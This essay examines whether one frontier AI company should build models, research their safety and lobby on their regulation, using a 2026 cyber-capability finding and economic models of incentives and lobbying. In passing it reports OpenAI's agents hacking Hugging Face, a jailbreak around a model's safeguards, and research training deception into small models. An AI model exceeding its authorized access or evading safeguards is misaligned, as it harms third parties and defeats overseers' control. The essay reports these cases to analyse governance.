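# Should one company build frontier AI, research its safety and lobby on its regulation?

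## One company, three roles

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They also do safety research, which means finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of AI models. Their third role is policy advocacy, which means lobbying legislators, drafting bills, testifying, arguing in public and spending money on politics to influence the laws that will govern them.

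The company that builds a model usually learns of the model's dangers first and can study it more closely than anyone else. Anthropic cited this advantage, "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", when it set up a research institute in March 2026. But the company also earns money from the model whose dangers it is judging, and it advises legislators on how to regulate such models.

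### One finding in 2026

In the spring of 2026 a single finding at Anthropic passed through all three roles in under three months.

Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had trained, could find security flaws in software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

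Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* on the blog of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group that probes models for dangerous abilities. They were less concerned that the model could find flaws than that it could turn a flaw into a working component of an attack and then join such components into a complete one. They call this second ability a main reason why Anthropic held the model back from general release.

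Mythos Preview was also a product. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of that class at scale, once it had better safeguards. Seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company cited "swift progress" on those safeguards and said that all customers would soon get such models. By mid-June it had released two, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

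Anthropic raised policy from the start, mentioning talks with US officials in its April announcement and arguing that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the finding as his main evidence for binding regulation. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had until then mostly asked for transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He argued that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. He proposed a regime like the one for aircraft, in which third parties test the most powerful models and the government can block a release. Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in an *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and who either earn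 over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

According to Anthropic's head of federal affairs, federal policymakers then wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and the company drafted one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. The company understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the jailbreak was narrow and the abilities it exposed were widely available in rival models, and objected to the recall of a commercial product for those reasons. The company repeated that the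 government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) traced the block to warnings from companies including Amazon, whose cloud business was one of the April launch partners. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was also working with the government on a policy for handling future cases.

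Each of these steps is defensible on its own. The alarm in April was about what the model could do, and the reassurance in June was about a gap in a released product's safeguards, so the two don't contradict each other. But the disagreement was entirely about whether that gap was narrow. The public was in a poor position to judge, because the government's letter gave no specifics and the other account came from the company whose product was off the market.

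### How the roles came together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no product to protect. Its goal, according to Fortune (2025), was to build better-than-human AI that benefits humanity, so it combined building and safety from the start. It soon added policy work. Daniela Amodei was its vice president of safety and policy, according to an InterCapital profile for investors. Her brother Dario was vice president of research.

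In 2021 the two of them and five colleagues left to found Anthropic, which had a safety team before it had a product. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get on.

The founders had concluded that the wrong people were in charge of a company that built advanced AI and studied its dangers, so they started another such company with different people in charge. Dario Amodei still makes their argument for doing so. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which he wrote that not building the technology may hand it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic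 has looked for a middle way.

On this view, advocacy is part of safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains recommendations for the whole industry that the company uses to plan both its own precautions and its public policy work. For models that could help design new biological weapons, one planned precaution is to write policy recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat and share them with policymakers.

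### Who holds which role

Anthropic reorganized its teams in March 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former head of policy, took over the new Anthropic Institute with its three research teams, and Sarah Heck took over policy, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported. One of Clark's teams was the Frontier Red Team, so when Anthropic announced the Mythos finding a month later, its red team belonged to an institute led by the company's former head of policy. Nothing suggests that anyone distorted the finding, but the research and policy roles are closely connected. Another of the three teams, Societal Impacts, works closely with the policy team, according to Anthropic's *Research* page. A federal lobbying registration for the company, on file with the Clerk of the House, lists the subject of the lobbying in one line as "safety, development and use of artificial intelligence".

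In August Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic said he gave up a seat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to take the job.

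OpenAI moved its safety teams in July 2026, and they now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web, which cited *Wired*. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that the company keeps a separate head of preparedness, who deals with severe harms. OpenAI also published a plan for federal regulation, eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's plan critically.

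Both companies have a layer of oversight above these teams. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it is justified partly by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Alignment and Interpretability teams; Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research within the Anthropic Institute | Safety teams, including safety systems; a head of preparedness |
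| Who leads it | Jack Clark (the Institute) | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| Policy advocacy | Public Policy team under Sarah Heck; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as chief global affairs officer; registered lobbyists from both parties; a Washington office from 2026 | Its own plan for federal regulation |
| Layer above | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for some decisions | Safety and Security Committee, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair |
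| Sources | Anthropic, Axios, GovAI | The Next Web, Engadget, Institute for Security and Technology, Fortune |

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of much larger companies, which had lobbyists in Washington long before they trained large language models. Those lobbyists also work on advertising, privacy and competition law. At xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, much of the advocacy has come from Musk himself. In 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

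### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the combined company constantly mix up three questions: whether its safety research is sound, whether that research gets enough resources, and whether legislators can trust its advocacy. Answering one settles very little about the others.

Soundness is the easiest to check from outside. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that the institute's own tests found a step up over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages, though abilities in the field were already rising fast. For flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, each a short fingerprint that identifies a document without revealing its contents. Once the document is released, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. Neither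 check requires trusting the company, but both cover only what it chose to test and announce.

A company can also do honest safety research but far too little of it. Published findings are weak evidence of whether it does enough, because readers don't see the projects that never got staff or computing time. Organization charts are not much better. Engadget reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the July merger by saying that safety staff would get "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web noted that it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Both descriptions fit the same chart, and choosing between them would require information about budgets and about launches that safety staff managed to delay.

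Advocacy is even harder to trust, because no experiment can settle what the law should be. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until lobbying shortened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Someone could fully accept the Mythos finding and still favour either period. OpenAI and Anthropic also have broadly similar technical knowledge but ask for different laws. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that OpenAI's plan is most detailed on structural matters, above all preemption (when federal law displaces state laws on the same matter), and much vaguer about how to measure models and which institutions would assess them. Anthropic asks Congress not to preempt state law unless the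 federal regime is at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Commercial interest could explain the difference, and so could honest disagreement.

People often let their answer to one of these questions influence their answer to another when it shouldn't. Dario Amodei's essay goes from a well-supported finding about software flaws to a particular design for a regulator, and the design gains some credibility from the finding. Critics do the reverse, letting their objections to Anthropic's role in policy count against its research. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan. He may be right about that, but it doesn't change the fact that OpenBSD had a security flaw.

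### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, could bias a judgment that others rely on. Having one does not imply bad faith. For example, a judge who steps aside from a case because she owns shares in a company involved is not admitting wrongdoing.

Sincerity does not remove a conflict of interest. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that safety decisions that hurt profits would move the share price and give investors reason to press the company. Dario Amodei had said at the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Both could be right, since Amodei was stating an intention and Tallarita was describing the incentives that would work against it.

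A conflict of interest can bias a company in either direction. A company that wants to sell a model widely has a reason to play down its dangers. It may also have reasons to exaggerate them, if alarm attracts security customers, improves its reputation for candour or leads to rules that rivals will find harder to meet. The Mythos announcement warned about a dangerous ability and, a few paragraphs later, gave a price for it. Evidence is needed to establish whether a bias exists in a given case and how large it is.

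### The ladder of remedies

Remedies for a conflict differ in how much of the shared interest they cut away. From the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Disclosure: the company keeps all its roles and publishes what others need in order to discount its judgments, such as who paid for a study and what it left out.
2. A firewall: rules inside the organization limit contact, information or pay links between two functions. A developer could, for instance, forbid bonuses for safety researchers that depend on a launch.
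3. A separate legal entity: the function gets its own board and accounts, though the same owners may still profit from both sides.
4. Separate ownership: different people own the two functions, so that neither gains when the other does.
5. An outside body: a regulator, a public institute or an independent assessor makes the judgment, and the developer supplies access.

The third and fourth are both forms of structural separation. Anthropic's split between its Institute and its policy team is a division of labour and doesn't fit any of the five. It would become a firewall only if the company added rules on who may talk to whom, and when.

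Anthropic itself wants the law to require the top rung of the ladder for model testing. Its framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would require evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. It suggests that the government rate these evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. It also floats a common industry fund to pay them, which is meant to avoid the "issuer-pays" arrangement, in which the party being judged pays the judge, as bond issuers pay rating agencies. An outside body that a developer picks and pays could well be less independent than a strict firewall, so the order of the ladder is only a rough guide.

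Moving up also means losing the closeness to the model that made the developer's research valuable, so the framework would give outside evaluators the unredacted risk reports and access to the developer's most capable models.

The ladder of remedies applies less well to lobbying, because an outside body can take over a company's model testing but not its petitions to Congress, which the First Amendment protects. The milder remedies still apply. A developer can disclose what it asks for in private meetings and keep its researchers' unpublished findings from its lobbyists.

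## Theory: what a developer gains and loses by doing its own safety research

The loss from moving up the ladder of remedies depends on how much closeness to the model helps safety research. The best-known answer from a developer is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why a company that fears powerful AI would build it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, summarizes the reasoning as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

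The bet can succeed only if working at the frontier gives a developer some advantage. Anthropic and its defenders name four: a developer there can see dangers that smaller models don't show, use access that outsiders lack, apply findings sooner, and influence rivals.

### What the bet assumes

People disagree about whether powerful AI is coming regardless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, argued that it is in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#226*. Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to go slowly but speeds up because the others might. Karnofsky thinks this explains almost nothing, because too many of the companies don't want to slow down and some don't believe in the danger. He thinks those companies would be delighted if Anthropic quit. Even if everyone who shares his worries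 stayed away from AI companies, he would expect AI development to slow only slightly and the outcome to be worse on balance.

Nobody can test that estimate, and its author has a large financial stake in the company it favours. It also covers only the case in which worried people withdraw and nothing else changes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to Anthropic to help write the specification of Claude's character, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will do it anyway. Enforced international limits would remove that excuse. The bet therefore makes sense only while such limits can't be achieved, and a company that relies on it ought to be helping to make them possible.

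Anthropic gave four reasons for working with the largest models. The most serious problems may arise only in models near human level. Some safety methods, such as Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. Finally, if large models do prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from studying them.

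The same essay contains good counter-examples to this premise. Anthropic planned to train deception and similar traits into small models because they were too weak to do harm. Its early successes in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, were also on small language models. So the premise holds for some safety research, but nobody knew in 2023 how much. The Mythos finding strongly supports the premise, since a weaker model could not have shown how well the new one builds complete attacks.

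A developer that builds frontier models to study them can also push the frontier forward, which Anthropic called "a difficult trade-off". It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Some early investors took this as a lasting commitment to such restraint. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's reluctance to advance the frontier was genuine but could be outweighed by other considerations, and notes that a lasting commitment would conflict with the company's present policy. Anthropic now does more to advance the frontier in order to study it than it did when it described the trade-off.

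Few people on either side deny that outsiders are at a disadvantage. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. But he took this as a reason to leave, and was about to join METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI systems.

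His choice points to a weakness in the access argument. Outsiders lack computing power because it costs money, whereas developers choose to withhold access. A developer may have good reasons to do so, such as the risk that someone steals the model. Even so, it can't treat outsiders' ignorance as fixed, because it could reduce much of that ignorance by granting access under contract.

Such contracts still need cooperative people on the inside. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff there saw risks before anyone else and then relied on outside experts to work out what to do about them. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The three say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders like this. If they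 are right, a contract that grants access can be much less useful than it looks.

The most intuitively plausible premise is that a developer can use its own safety findings sooner. A researcher who finds a fault can tell the people who train the model the same day. Karnofsky adds that a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. His interviewers give the example of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to get around a model's safeguards.

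Colleagues have most reason to hurry, though, when a finding also improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. It makes models better behaved and easier to sell, so people in the field have long argued over whether it counted as safety research. Anthropic says it did, because later safety methods build on it and because profitable safety work encourages developers to do more. That is a fair defence of this technique, but it doesn't apply to a finding whose only practical effect is to delay a launch.

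Defenders of the combined company partly concede this. Karnofsky's hopes rest on measures that reduce risk a lot and cost a company very little. Carlsmith is wary of assuming that Anthropic would do the right thing if doing so would cripple its business. The argument for combining these roles is therefore strongest for precautions that cost the company little.

A developer is supposed to influence its rivals through recruitment, in what is often called a "race to the top". The company takes a precaution, researchers who care about safety prefer to work there, and competitors copy the precaution to keep their staff. Fortune (2024) saw signs of this preference among researchers when Jan Leike left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic. Experienced researchers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million at the time. As for copying, 80,000 Hours noted that Anthropic, OpenAI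 and DeepMind had all published similar policies, under which they test new models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as the list of abilities grows.

The theory predicts similar policies, but pressure from governments or a shared circle of researchers could also have produced them. The software researcher Andy Matuschak raises a more basic doubt in his notes on the 2023 essay *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*. He complains that the essay never explains why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. It also doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster. A leading developer can also weaken norms, because loosening its own policy gives every rival an excuse to do the same.

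### The call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit the frontier developers (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe whatever let him continue the research he loved.

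Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he complains that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that China would otherwise get there first. He also rejects each American company's belief that it alone would deploy the technology morally, which is close to the calculated bet. He doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, and would like people who leave the companies to join efforts such as LawZero. He founded that nonprofit in 2025, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, so he too has an interest in the outcome, though he has no shareholders.

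Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. He adds that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win over consumers.

The point about recruiting complicates the argument for a race to the top, which assumes that a reputation for safety attracts talented people. If it does, some of those people will make models more capable. Karnofsky says an exodus of worried people would slow AI down a little, because many of them now work on capabilities out of concern for safety.

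Carlsmith tried to limit the respectability he would lend Anthropic by joining it. His essay announcing the move said that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. Few new employees publish anything like this, so most people will take an ordinary employee's decision to join as an endorsement.

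The usual reply to Bengio and Ellen is that somebody else will take the job. A commenter under Ellen's post argued that the replacement will on average be less skilled and less concerned about safety, that the company will advertise its safety work anyway, and that one fewer person will argue for caution in its meetings. Beliefs inside an organization tend to converge, so losing people who argue for caution also changes what their colleagues think.

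Ellen answered that this treats a collective choice as an individual one. If the organizations that send idealistic people to AI companies stopped doing so, a whole community would notice that something was wrong, and the companies would lose standing with the public. He would rather see less talented and less respectable people take the jobs. The individual view also dulls people's concern. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part of it as safely as they could. Even if Karnofsky is right that the companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, their safety staff could be in one.

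Coxon's resignation is also some evidence that leaving can draw public attention to AI risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that attention surged in the following days, partly because company heads called for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. People listened to Coxon and these colleagues because they had worked or still worked at Anthropic, so a rule against ever joining such a company would have kept them from being heard.

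The effect of researchers leaving depends largely on how scarce good safety researchers are. If companies can easily replace them, their departure does little harm to safety and doesn't slow development. If replacements are hard to find, the safety teams shrink first, because the people most likely to act on Bengio's letter already work on safety.

### Rewards for what the company can measure

The argument so far has been largely about motives and character. Two economic models leave these out and show what follows if people respond to pay in the usual way.

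*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. It argues that most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they will teach what is on the test and neglect students' curiosity.

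Suppose that a worker at a frontier developer has two tasks. One is improving the product, which shows up in benchmark scores, launch dates and revenue. The other is safety research, whose best result may be an accident that never happens. In a simplified version, the model goes like this:

1. The worker divides effort between the tasks. Both draw on the same limited attention, so more work on one makes work on the other more tiring.
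2. The employer gets a noisy measure of product work and no measure of safety work. It can offer a salary plus a bonus, *b*, for each unit of measured output.
3. The worker adds product effort until one more unit is as tiring as the bonus is worth. Each added unit pulls *k* units of effort away from safety.
4. The employer takes this into account and chooses the most valuable bonus:

*b* = (V₁ − *k*V₂) / (1 + *r*σ²/*e*)

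Here V₁ is what one more unit of product effort is worth to the employer, and V₂ is what one more unit of safety effort is worth. The denominator adjusts for risk. In it, *r* is how much the worker dislikes uncertain pay, σ² is the noise in the measure, and *e* is how much product effort rises when the bonus goes up by one.

In an invented example that ignores risk, the formula's denominator is 1. Product effort is worth 10, safety effort is worth 8, and each unit of product effort displaces half a unit of safety effort. The best bonus is then 10 − 4 = 6. If safety effort is worth 20 instead, the best bonus is 10 − 10 = 0, and the employer should pay a flat salary even though it can measure product work well.

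The formula uses the value of safety to the employer. A company that would bear only a quarter of the harm from an accident might value safety effort at 2 instead of 8, and would then set the bonus at 9. That bonus is too high from the public's point of view, even though the company has made no mistake and nobody in it has acted in bad faith.

AI companies pay much of their employees' bonuses in shares. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader urged him to refuse them because he might one day have to judge whether more training was safe. An Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his own shares influencing such decisions and that his social environment biased him far more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said the sums were too large for him to turn down casually.

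Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another, so that it can reward the first kind strongly without drawing effort away from the second. This supports a separate safety team on flat pay, which a single company can set up, but it doesn't directly support splitting the company. The managers who divide computing power between the teams then face the same problem, and company records are the place to look for what they do. Moving the work outside the company doesn't remove the problem either, because an evaluator paid per report has a reason to write many quick ones.

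### Two advocates or one investigator

A further problem is that a good investigator may find evidence that undoes their own earlier work. Dewatripont and Tirole modelled this in *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a decision maker can keep things as they are or move in either of two opposite directions. Evidence may exist for each direction, but somebody has to search for it. The decision maker can't observe the effort that goes into a search, and can tie pay only to the final decision.

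In this invented example, a regulator could loosen or tighten the rules on releasing AI models. Each search costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding good evidence. If searches find evidence for only one direction, the regulator moves that way. If they find evidence for both or neither, the rules stay the same.

Suppose the regulator hires one investigator to search in both directions, and each search costs 1. Paying for an unchanged rule would reward doing nothing, so the investigator earns money only if the rule changes. One search brings a change 30% of the time. If two searches both succeed, their findings cancel out, so the rule changes only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points, and the investigator needs a reward of at least 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3, to make it worthwhile. The regulator then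 expects to pay 0.42 × 8.3 = 3.5 for searches that cost 2.

If each search succeeds half the time, two searches change the rule exactly as often as one, so no reward will get the second search done.

Suppose the regulator now hires two advocates, paying one only if the rules loosen and the other only if they tighten. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance. A reward of about 4.8 is enough, because each advocate then expects to earn 1, the cost of the search. The regulator gets both searches for an expected total of 2, and the arrangement still works when each search succeeds half the time. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows pay to depend on the information itself as well as the decision, and again finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

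A developer that makes the case for releasing its model and also looks for reasons to hold it back is in the lone investigator's position. Anthropic describes an internal division of labour between a "blue team" that develops training methods and a "red team" that looks for their limits. But the red team's members aren't advocates in the economists' sense, because they don't gain when their evidence stops a launch, and may lose if they hold shares.

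The model is too favorable to outside critics in one respect, because it assumes that both advocates are equally likely to find evidence. If the developer's search succeeds 30% of the time and the critic's 5%, the regulator will mostly hear from the developer. Competition between them can't make up for the critic's inability to examine the AI system. If a public body does the search instead, it's unclear why its staff would search hard. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* starts from the concern that public agents' private incentives to gather information may not match the public interest.

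### Access, budget and freedom to publish

In another invented example, researchers inside a developer get 2 units of computing power and outsiders get 4. Outsiders make one finding per unit, and insiders make three because of their access. Outsiders publish everything they find, but insiders publish only 60%. The insiders know more because they make 6 findings and the outsiders make 4. But the public learns more from the outsiders, who publish all 4, than from the insiders, who publish 3.6.

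It takes little to change that ranking:

| What changes | Inside findings | Inside, public | Outside, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Insiders publish 70% | 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Insiders get 3 units of compute | 9 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Insiders are only twice as productive | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Outsiders get partial access and become 1.5 times as productive | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |

Outsiders produce more public findings in total only because they have twice the computing power. Per unit of computing power, insiders produce 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 public findings and outsiders produce 1. Moving the insiders' 2 units outside would cut the public total from 7.6 to 6, and all findings from 10 to 6. The move would add to public knowledge only if better access let outsiders produce more than 1.8 findings from each unit moved. This comparison also assumes that the developer would give the units to outsiders.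 If it closed its safety team and used the units for its product instead, only the outsiders' 4 findings would remain.

The value of a safety finding depends on whether the developer acts on it as well as on whether it is published. Suppose a developer's engineers act on half of their colleagues' 6 findings and a fifth of the 4 that outsiders publish. The model then benefits from 3 inside findings and 0.8 outside findings, even though the public learned more from the outsiders. A legislator concerned with public knowledge and an engineer concerned with the model's safety could reasonably prefer different arrangements.

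The 40% of findings that insiders keep back could be the most important number in the example, but it doesn't show what those findings are. Some may be details of unrepaired software flaws, withheld to protect people, and others may be results that would embarrass a launch, withheld to protect the company. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors face. Disclosure probably does a developer the most commercial harm when the findings are the most alarming. If such findings make up most of the missing 2.4, the 3.6 that the public sees will make the model look safer than the researchers know it to be. Only evidence on what developers withhold can settle whether that happens.

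## Theory: when to believe a company that lobbies on its own regulation

Members of Congress have to write AI law knowing mostly what developers choose to publish, and the same developers propose what the law should say. Legislators rarely ignore these proposals, and they have some good reasons not to.

### Why legislators listen

A congressional office works on dozens of subjects with a small staff, while a lobbyist works on one or two. From this difference, Hall and Deardorff (2006) developed the theory in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying is mainly free labour for legislators who already want what the lobbyist wants. Lobbyists analyse policy, draft amendments, write speeches and count likely votes. One senator said lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading.

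This theory explains facts that would be puzzling if lobbyists mainly bought votes. Lobbyists spend most of their time on their firmest supporters, whose votes they already have. Their campaign contributions are also small. In one careful study of farm bills, the extra contributions that supposedly bought votes in 1985 came to only $180. Research groups with no campaign money to give get meetings too. Serlin and You (2026), who study lobbying on trade, also think the evidence fits badly with an exchange of favours.

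A lobbyist can't introduce a bill, so somebody in the legislator's office usually has to drop other work and help the lobbyist finish the draft. Hall and Deardorff therefore compare lobbying to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient also contributes. The lobbyist's subject gets more of the office's time, and subjects without a lobbyist may get less.

Anthropic's draft bill fits this description well. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices already working on the subject.

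Allies have little reason to deceive each other, and Hall and Deardorff add that lying can ruin a lobbyist. But they concede that allies who share a goal may still disagree about which policy would achieve it, which again gives them a reason to mislead each other. Such disagreements are common in AI law. For example, a legislator's office and a developer can both want a federal safety law but differ on who should be able to block a release.

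Lobbying also raises a problem of fairness, even when nobody lies. Business groups can afford far more of this labour than others, so legislators work hardest on the subjects that business cares about. Hall and Deardorff write that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A legislator might, for example, have gladly used a better draft from a university if anyone there had had time to write one.

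### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an expert's goals differ somewhat from the listener's, the listener can believe such statements about broad categories but not about exact values.

In an invented example, the danger from a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company knows the danger and wants rules 10 points laxer.

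If the legislator believed exact figures, a company that knew the danger was 60 would report 50. The legislator would learn to add 10 to every report, the company would start to subtract 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

The legislator can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is above or below 70. If it says "below", the legislator sets the rules at 35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", at 85. If the danger is really 60, the company would like rules at 50. Since 35 is closer to 50 than 85 is, it truthfully says "below". If the danger is 80, the company would like rules at 70. Since 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is, it truthfully says "above". The company never gains by lying, but the legislator learns much less than the company knows.

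The company can convey more when their goals are closer together. With a gap of 5 points instead of 10, it could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. With a gap of 25 or more, nothing it said would help. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who shares the listener's goals can reveal everything, while one whose goals are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful.

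So a legislator could reasonably believe a developer that says its models have become much more dangerous, but still give little weight to its view on whether the government needs 30 or 90 days to test them.

### Capture and rivals' costs

The legislator in that example knew that the company wanted laxer rules. Real legislators often can't be sure of that, because some companies benefit from strict rules.

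The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He thought an industry with political power would usually seek limits on new competitors rather than subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the subsidies. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

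His most detailed case was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks.

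Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The phrase has since become the usual name for the process by which regulation comes to serve the industry it governs.

Stigler's rule is too sweeping. A reply on ProMarket argues that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a rule will do good, so researchers should ask where regulators get their information and whom they find credible. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later defended a milder version. A rule can be good for the public and still favour large companies. Established manufacturers can more easily afford the tests required for new drugs, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

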